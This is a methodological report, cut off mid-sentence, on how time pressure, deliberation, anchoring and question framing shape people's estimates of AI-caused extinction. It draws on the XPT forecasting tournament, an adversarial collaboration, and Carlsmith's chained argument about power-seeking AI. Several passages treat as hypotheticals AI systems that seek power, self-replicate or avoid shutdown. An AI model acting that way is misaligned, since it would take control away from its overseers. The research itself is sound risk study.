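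People may also pay less attention to probability when an outcome frightens them, as extinction does. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested whether haste makes this worse in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* Their 153 students chose between medicines with stated chances of side effects, such as a 10% chance of insomnia, and between gambles with equivalent losses of money. The chances went as low as 0.3%. People usually choose less well when side effects are at stake, apparently because they compare how bad the outcomes are and neglect how likely they are. Telling students to choose as fast as possible didn't widen the gap between the medical and the money choices, and on some measures slightly narrowed it. If people don't neglect probability for lack of time, giving them more time may not help.

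### Hurried ratings of hazards

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports the closest experiment to a public survey of risk. In it, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, including pesticides, nuclear power and bicycles, on one seven-point scale for risk to society and another for benefit. Half of them saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they clicked.

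Finucane and colleagues suspected that people base their ratings of a technology's risks and benefits on a general good or bad feeling about it. If so, someone who likes pesticides will rate them as useful and safe, and time pressure should strengthen the link between the two ratings. For each of 23 items, they correlated students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

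The time pressure was mild. Hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating, and the others took about 5.5. Any effect of the pressure may have come from anxiety or distraction as well as from having less time to think.

A stronger link between two ratings doesn't mean the ratings were higher. Cigarettes, for example, averaged 6.22 for risk under time pressure and 6.33 without it. The students also never gave probabilities, and someone who rates a risk 6 out of 7 could have almost any probability in mind. One idea probably does carry over, which is that hurried respondents may report how they feel about AI when asked about its risks. To check for this, a designer can ask on a separate page how beneficial respondents expect AI to be, and see whether those answers are more strongly linked to extinction estimates in a group given less time.

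### Anchoring and unfinished adjustment

Anchoring may also depend on time. On one account, people start from a number they have just seen or thought of, adjust it as considerations come to mind, and stop too soon. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* describes a well-known experiment in which school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the numbers were shown in rising order and 2,250 when they were shown in falling order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by too little.

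All the students had five seconds, so the experiment doesn't show what more time would have done. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of time in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), by varying the penalties for slowness and errors when people estimated quantities. People adjusted less from the starting number when the penalty for slowness was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had chosen that number themselves or the experimenter had supplied it. More time to adjust seems to reduce anchoring, at least when people know something that can guide the adjustment.

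A respondent to an extinction survey might start from 50%, the middle of a slider. Suppose their considered belief is 1 in 10,000 and each adjustment closes half of the remaining gap. How quickly they approach that belief then depends on whether they measure the gap in percentage points or in orders of magnitude (on the log-odds scale).

| Adjustments made | Estimate, halving the gap in percentage points | Estimate, halving the gap in log-odds |
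|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.013% |

After five adjustments, the estimate from the person who thinks in percentage points is still more than 150 times too high, while the estimate from the person who thinks in orders of magnitude is only a third too high. More time improves both estimates, but the scale makes far more difference than a few extra adjustments.

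Real adjustment may not be this steady. In the Bayesian model of anchoring, a person gives some probability to the anchor being exactly right, and the more they trust it, the less they adjust away from it. In simulations of several rounds of adjustment, the bias soon disappeared under one rule for setting the new starting point after each round, but was extremely persistent under another. The same model reproduces what Kirchler and colleagues found about gains and losses, because a person who has time for only one adjustment stays closer to the anchor. Time pressure may therefore affect choices without switching people to a separate, emotional way of thinking.

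A direct test of whether more time reduces anchoring on extinction questions needs four groups. Respondents see either a high or a low starting number and get either a short or a long time to answer. If more time does reduce anchoring, the answers of the two long-time groups will be closer together than those of the two short-time groups. Even then, the long-time answers may be no more accurate.

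### Asking the same person twice

A designer can also get more thought from a respondent by asking the same question again later. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) twice asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay probably works because people forget their first answer and their reasons for it, so they make partly different mistakes. This fits the idea that people base each answer on a fresh sample of what they know.

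Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig got a similar benefit without the wait in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). Students estimated the dates of historical events twice. Averaging the two estimates barely improved accuracy for students who simply answered again. It helped more when students had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again from that new perspective, so the added benefit came from instructed reflection and not from time alone.

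Both experiments used questions with known answers, none of which were tiny probabilities. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between a person's two answers. If someone's estimates have a constant bias *b* and independent random errors with standard deviation *s*, both in orders of magnitude, the expected squared error is *b*² + *s*² for one answer and *b*² + *s*²/2 for the average of two. If the person overstates a risk by two orders of magnitude and the random error is half an order, averaging reduces the squared error from 4.25 to 4.125, about 3%. Compression is a constant bias of this kind, so asking twice does little to correct it.

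### People who run out of time

Deadlines can bias results even when people are randomly assigned to them, because those who miss the deadline give no answer and differ from those who meet it. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, measured this difference by having 379 people, mostly students, choose between gambles both with and without time pressure. The time limits were 20% below the median time in pilot sessions, and 90 participants ran out of time at least once.

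Without time pressure, those 90 made better choices than everyone else, with an average expected value of −€1.06 compared with −€1.21, and took longer (324 seconds versus 221). A researcher who dropped them would lose many of the most careful people from the hurried group and none from the unhurried one, which would make time pressure look more harmful than it is. The same could happen in an extinction survey if the people who run out of time are the ones trying to work out a very small number. Dropping them would raise the average estimate even though no one had changed their estimate.

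Kocher and colleagues mention research on cooperation that excluded about half of its participants for missing the time limit, but in the experiments of Kirchler and colleagues only about 3% to 6% of hurried answers were missing. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, lists several remedies for missed deadlines. Researchers can accept late answers and analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, give people practice rounds, or charge them money for each second they take. Accepting late answers keeps the groups comparable but weakens the time pressure. Delays are easier to enforce than deadlines because the experimenter can hide the submit button until the delay ends but can't force anyone to answer in time.

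Capraro also points out that participants can start thinking before the timer starts. Researchers limit time only on the decision page, because a limit on the instructions would stop some participants from understanding the task. Participants can therefore spend as long as they like on the instructions and plan their answer there. For this reason, Kirchler and colleagues removed a reminder of the seven-second limit from the instructions in two of their experiments.

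Time limits are especially hard to set for extinction questions because the definitions take so long to read. In the XPT they ran to three pages. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through 28 words in seven seconds and needs half a minute for a 120-word question. A deadline on the answer page mostly tests reading speed if the definitions are on that page, and limits only the last part of the thinking if they are on an earlier one.

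One weakness of a forced delay is that people can spend it doing something else. Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 people online to 18 conditions, including deadlines of 5 and 10 seconds and delays of 10 and 20 seconds, and gave them questions with a tempting wrong answer. Asking people to justify their answers made them more reflective, as did paying them for correct ones, but a brief delay did not. The 20-second wait that helped Austrian students choose the right bowl of jellybeans took place in a laboratory, where there was little else to do.

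### What a survey designer can defend

There is no good reason to put a deadline on an extinction question. A deadline makes answers more erratic, may strengthen the influence of general feelings about AI, and loses some of the most careful respondents. Without one, respondents can take as long as they need to read the question.

A short lock on the answer box is a defensible way to stop people from clicking through without reading. The designer can set its length by timing a few people as they read the question aloud, since the 7 and 20 seconds used in the experiments suited much shorter questions. Presenting the lock as a correction for overestimates of small risks would be wrong. None of these experiments made people wait longer than 20 seconds before answering, so they don't support choosing five minutes over one.

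If the time allowed matters to the conclusions, the survey designer should assign it at random. One group could answer when ready and another after a minimum wait of several minutes, with both getting the same questions and no new information. Adding a few hazards whose risks are known, such as death from lightning, would show whether the longer wait made answers more accurate or only changed them. The analysis should include everyone, even people who left the page open and did something else.

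The number of respondents needed depends on how much estimates vary. If their standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is a guess, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level takes about 390 people in each group, and detecting a tenfold change takes about 35. A survey with 100 people in each group could therefore find no effect of time even if more time doubled the estimates.

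If the budget allows a second round, asking the same people again after about three weeks is probably a better use of money than a longer lock. Researchers can average the two answers and also see how stable people's estimates are. If someone says 1% in March and 1 in 100,000 in April, neither figure deserves much trust.

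## What hours or months of reading and argument change

The longest wait in the time-pressure experiments was 20 seconds. Three other studies asked people about AI-caused catastrophe, the kind of risk this report covers, before and after much longer periods, from about an hour to four months. None of them randomly assigned some participants to think for longer than others. Participants also received new information and argued with other people during those periods, so the extra time itself may explain none of the changes in their estimates.

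### An hour at a book event

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared an audience's answers to the same survey before and after a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to the lecture, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

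Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, out of 129 who answered beforehand and 113 who answered afterwards.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer crossed the boundary between two wide ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

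People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, estimates had no significant link with familiarity, so the event seems to have created the difference. People who had heard the arguments before may have already allowed for them. But people rated their own familiarity after the event, and the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates.

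Respondents also became more confident, especially the newcomers, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The added confidence is weak evidence that the new estimates were better, because a persuasive talk would raise confidence whether or not its argument was right.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and was far more worried than most groups. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a nearly identical question that did not assume unimpeded companies. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The poll's ranges also could not show changes below 5%, since someone who moved from 4% to 1 in a million would have ticked "under 5%" both times.

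### Four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants first answered alone, then argued in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction caused by AI.

The organisers wanted good arguments as well as good forecasts, so teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes in addition to any reward for predicting other people's forecasts. According to Morris, who reviewed the tournament for the Institute, participants wrote more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, and the organisers had expected the participants' estimates to converge.

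By the end, the median expert across all fields put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. AI was the most divisive topic. Karger gave the medians from the first and last stages in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
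|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 6% | 3% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Expert median divided by superforecaster median | 12 | 8 |
| Gap in log-odds (base 10) | 1.10 | 0.91 |

The gap in percentage points halved, but Karger pointed out that the ratio hardly changed, describing it as about ten to one at both the start and the end. If two people at 6% and 0.5% both halve their estimates, the gap shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.75, but one estimate is still 12 times the other. Something close to that happened here, as both medians fell and the experts' fell further.

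The relevant measure depends on the decision. A government that wants to keep a risk below 5% would care that the experts' estimate fell below that threshold, but the two groups' estimates of expected deaths still differ by a factor of eight.

The narrowing was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but Karger distrusted the test because the forecasters had talked to one another, so their forecasts were not independent. The experts may also have been reacting to the growing attention to AI safety at the time. Unless the first and last medians cover the same people, the experts' median could also have fallen because worried experts dropped out, even if no one changed their mind. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put dropout at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

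Morris describes how deliberation could make estimates worse. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its probability once asked to think about it. If longer attention kept inflating small probabilities, estimates should have risen over the four months, but they fell. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants were already thinking hard about extinction when they gave their first answers.

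Karger recalled participants revising their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. Appeals to authority were unpersuasive. When an expert relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one person's opinion and not evidence.

### Eight weeks of argument in pairs

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project that covered only AI and aimed to get more time from a few selected participants. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project also tests an objection that readers raised when the XPT results came out that July. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many XPT participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before,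 and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough.

The 11 "sceptics" had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. The organisers found many of them through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The labels are rough, since several sceptics considered themselves worried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

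The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other side, and they summarised each other's views.

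Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio fell from 250 to about 167. On the log-odds scale, the gap fell from 2.52 to 2.32, or about a fifth of an order of magnitude, which is about as much as in the XPT. The direction in which the sceptics moved is unclear, because their median rose while their mean fell.

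Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had responded much more strongly to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One cited a better understanding, possibly gained from the project, of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason.

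### What the two sides disagreed about

The organisers tested whether the disagreement came from different expectations for the next few years. If so, there should be questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 such questions, which they called "cruxes". Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them, and about an hour each on four of the most promising.

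One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

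This figure is small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to later being at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics expected little to change by 2030. They gave a METR finding of this kind about a 1% chance, but said that it would raise their estimate roughly tenfold, to 1%.

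The two groups agreed more on some longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing:

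| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. Over 1,000 years the two sides nearly agree on the total risk and differ mostly on when things would go wrong. But that total includes outcomes milder than extinction, and including them cuts the ratio between the two sides' estimates before 2100 from about 167 to less than 5. Scale compression may also make the totals more similar, since people who are unsure what could happen in the year 2800 tend to give answers nearer the middle of the scale.

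### Why the two sides stayed apart

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed. At the end, both sides named the best arguments for each position, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each side could state the other's case well. Learning the case for concern had still barely moved the sceptics' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This might suggest that learning about the subject raises estimates, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

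XPT participants had few chances for close contact, since they mostly exchanged written comments and no calls were required. One former participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the forecast's details had faded. The adversarial collaboration added regular calls and moderators, yet the two sides came no closer in log-odds than in the XPT. This counts against poor contact as the main cause of the continued disagreement, although 22 people are too few to rule it out. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have worked where 50 to 100 had not, but nobody has tried it.

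People who reason well could also keep disagreeing because they started with different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and all know one another's current estimates and that everyone is rational. The participants could see that they disagreed, so they either started with different probabilities or did not meet the theorem's other demanding conditions.

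To move from 0.10% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 333 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The sceptics' median moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change that evidence with a ratio of just 1.2 would produce. Either the arguments contained little evidence or the sceptics gave it too little weight, and we can't tell which from their answers.

XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) analyses the tournament's data and compares forecasts of a catastrophe that seemed to have little to do with AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. These differences could reflect people's general views of how fragile the world is, or their habits of answering, if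 "very unlikely" means 0.1% to one person and 0.01% to another. Habits can't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters, though, because the two groups gave almost the same estimate for extinction from causes such as asteroids.

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might not come from temperament, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past.

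Weak incentives are another possible explanation. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought because nobody could embarrass them about a forecast for 2100. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can sincerely expect slow progress for two years and disaster within eighty.

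Recruitment may have made both groups harder to persuade. According to another comment on the Institute's announcement, about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Karger also heard from three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides said they would find it highly informative if their own peers changed their minds, so people may partly be following others they trust.

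Changing minds is also hard in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Such collaborations can often test the disputed point with a study, but no study can test whether extinction will happen by 2100.

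### Separating time from news and company

None of the three studies can isolate the effect of deliberation. Comparing people who worked for 30 hours with those who worked for 80 would not help, because participants chose their own hours.

In these studies, long discussion did not make informed people agree or lower their estimates by several orders of magnitude. The members of the public whose question was changed went from 2% to 1 in 30 million. They moved nearly six orders of magnitude, about 30 times as far on a log scale as the gap closed in either long project. They had probably thought less about extinction beforehand, so experts might react less strongly to a new format.

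To measure the effects separately, a researcher could recruit one pool of people, ask everyone for an estimate, and randomly divide them into four groups for eight weeks:

- One group does nothing and answers again at the end, which shows the effect of news and of answering twice.
- One spends a fixed number of hours thinking and writing, without any new material.
- One spends the same hours with a reading list.
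- One gets the reading list and uses some of the hours for calls with people who disagree.

The difference between the first two groups is the closest available measure of the effect of time spent thinking, although it includes the effect of writing. The difference between the last two measures the added effect of conversation. Each group should include both worried and unworried people, and the analysis should use log-odds as well as percentage points.

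If estimates vary by 1.5 orders of magnitude, as guessed earlier, detecting a tenfold difference between two groups would take about 35 people in each. At 50 hours per person, the three active groups would need 5,250 hours in total. A study that measured each person's change from their first answer could be smaller, since those changes probably vary less than the estimates themselves. A cheaper study could give members of the public one hour each instead of 50, but its results might not apply to people who have spent years on the subject.

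## Using the time to build an estimate

Respondents who get an hour to think, with nothing to read and nobody to argue with, will use it in different ways. Some will consider how often similar events have happened. Others will write down everything that would have to go wrong for the catastrophe to occur, or list the different ways it could happen. Respondents with much the same beliefs can reach estimates twenty times apart by using different methods, so a researcher who only asks people to think carefully can't predict whether their estimates will rise or fall.

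### Starting from a frequency

Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next one. This is the Bayesian sampler's formula with β = 1 and no instances of the event. Setting β = 1 treats every rate as equally plausible at the start. Each trial without the event makes high rates less plausible, and 1/(*n* + 2) is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their updated plausibility.

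Humans have existed for between 200,000 and 300,000 years. The lower figure is 2,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05%. Counting in years instead gives almost the same answer, and a β of one half lowers it only to about 1 in 4,000.

The rule gives about a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100. That is roughly ten times XPT participants' estimate for extinction from causes outside human control, probably because the rule uses only the number of centuries that have passed without extinction.

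Humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries is weak evidence about the risk from a new technology. None of those centuries contained advanced AI, so surviving them is mainly evidence about how well humanity copes with other dangers. Counting only the years since a technology appeared can leave a record so short that the estimate comes mostly from the assumption that all rates of extinction are equally plausible. For example, nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, and applying Laplace's rule of succession to those years gives a 47% chance that they will do so by 2100, which hardly anyone believes.

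Some analysts use the frequency of smaller disasters to estimate the risk of extreme ones. Beard and colleagues describe estimates of extreme biological attacks and influenza pandemics that assume a curve linking a disaster's size to its frequency. The result depends heavily on the curve chosen. On one plausible power law (a curve on which a disaster 100 times deadlier is 10 times rarer), about 1 in 90 of the disasters that kill at least a million people would kill eight billion. On an exponential curve with an average toll of a million, practically none would. Beard and colleagues also report Gordon Woo's suggestion that analysts should sometimes count near misses, since a historical record probably contains too few very rare events.

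The frequency is still a useful starting point. To get from 0.04% to the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, a respondent needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10, and to get to the AI specialists' 3%, by about 80. Respondents can more easily argue about whether what they know about AI justifies a factor of 80 than about a bare percentage.

### Chains and routes

A respondent can also break extinction into parts. If extinction requires five things to happen, each with a 30% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the estimate is 0.3 to the power 5, or about 0.24%. If the respondent instead thinks of five separate routes to extinction and gives each 1%, the estimate is about 5%. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 20.

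The best-known chain for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge. The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith was at Open Philanthropy when he wrote it and moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025.

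| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
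| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total from about 5% to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but small increases in the probabilities of his premises are enough to produce it. Raising the first five by between 6 and 11 percentage points each takes the product from 5.1% to 10%. Treating the first two as certain raises it to 9.9%.

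Using low and high values for each premise, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had on his mind. He also wrote that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already worried about it, and that this probably affects his judgment.

### Objections to chained estimates

People who multiply the probabilities of successive steps often forget to update each one on the earlier steps having happened. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, which comes to about 2%. In *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) recounts the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that the sixth probability should be the chance of passing that stage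 given that Trump had already passed the other five. A candidate who has passed five stages is much stronger than Silver had assumed at the start. Trump won the nomination, although one result can't show that 2% was wrong.

The same mistake would distort the five conditions at 30% each. If someone would find the second condition very surprising, learning that it had happened should change their view of the remaining three. Someone who accounts for this might answer 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, which multiply to 5% instead of 0.24%.

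The number of premises also matters, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. If someone never gives a premise more than 90%, multiplying the probabilities of ten premises yields at most 35%, even if each premise is 99% certain and the right total is 90%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the suspicion that with enough stages a person can make almost anything look improbable, including things that happen.

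Finally, some of the "necessary" conditions may not be necessary. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his total a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

To check whether length affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded both versions as reasons for expecting humanity to be fine, and got about 95%. He admits the test is limited, since he was used to the original six premises and tried to make the numbers agree.

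None of this makes a direct guess better. Carlsmith points out that a single question can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events do require all of them. Van Gelder discusses the opposite error, in which people fail to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events and so overestimate the chance that all of them happen. Chains can also hide the analyst's preferences. Beard and colleagues mention Hellman's four-step estimate of the risk of nuclear war, for which he openly picked evidence so as not to seem "alarmist".

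Adding up routes can go wrong in the same way. TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* notes that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes the total much too high. Someone who gives each of 20 routes a 1% chance, when the right figure is 0.1%, gets a total of about 20% instead of 2%. Leaving routes out is also a mistake. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6% from losing control of AGI, and about 12% when it includes other disasters that AGI could cause or worsen.

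### How a list changes the answer

People give higher totals when they see the routes listed, even if they already knew about all of them. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it feels, and

judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)

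Unpacking a description into specific cases usually increases its support. Suppose "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has 99, so the estimate is 1%. If listing five ways it could happen raises the support for extinction to 3, the estimate rises to 2.9%. If the respondent then also lists ways humanity could survive, and support for survival rises to 297, the estimate returns to 1%.

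In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and those three plus "none of the above" got 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

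In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. Random misreading of memories, as in the noise model, would also push the sum above 100%, but the doctors would have had to misread about a third of their memories to reach 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students only two possibilities, survival or death in hospital, the average estimates added up to 99%.

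All of these probabilities were above 10%, so the size of the effect for a risk of 1 in 10,000 is unknown. Its direction is not entirely reliable either. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the parts sometimes added up to less than the whole and sometimes to more.

Attaching numbers to the routes can reverse the effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Some also read about seven kinds of flea that spread it, and others saw a separate probability for each kind, such as 8%. Across 13 experiments on various topics, people judged an outcome less likely after seeing the small probabilities of its causes, even when they had read the correct total. Most of these judgments were about how likely something felt, not estimates of an unknown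 risk. Still, a questionnaire that introduces AI risk with a published probability for each route may lower people's estimates.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probability estimates depend on how many categories the researcher offers, because their answers are biased towards an equal split. People seem to start from the equal split and adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis also showed it.

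*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an answer as a mixture of the evidence and a prior belief. If the prior is an equal split and has a weight of 10%, which is an invented figure, a respondent who believes that the risk of extinction is 0.1% will answer as follows:

| Categories offered | Equal-split share for extinction | Answer for extinction |
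|---|---|---|
| Extinction or survival | 50% | 5.1% |
| Extinction, or one of five kinds of survival | 17% | 1.8% |
| One of five causes of extinction, or survival | 83% | 8.4% |

A question's wording alone can suggest how to divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, and "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, 49% of answers to questions of the second kind matched an equal split over all the possibilities, compared with 19% for the first kind. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of that study's experiments with 603 Americans. The effect appeared again, though more weakly, in most of the questions about probabilities, but it did not appear consistently in a choice between bets.

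The question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" seems to have two possible answers, which gives people who know little about the subject another reason to start from 50%.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A respondent who has worked through a long argument may end up with a figure like 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then

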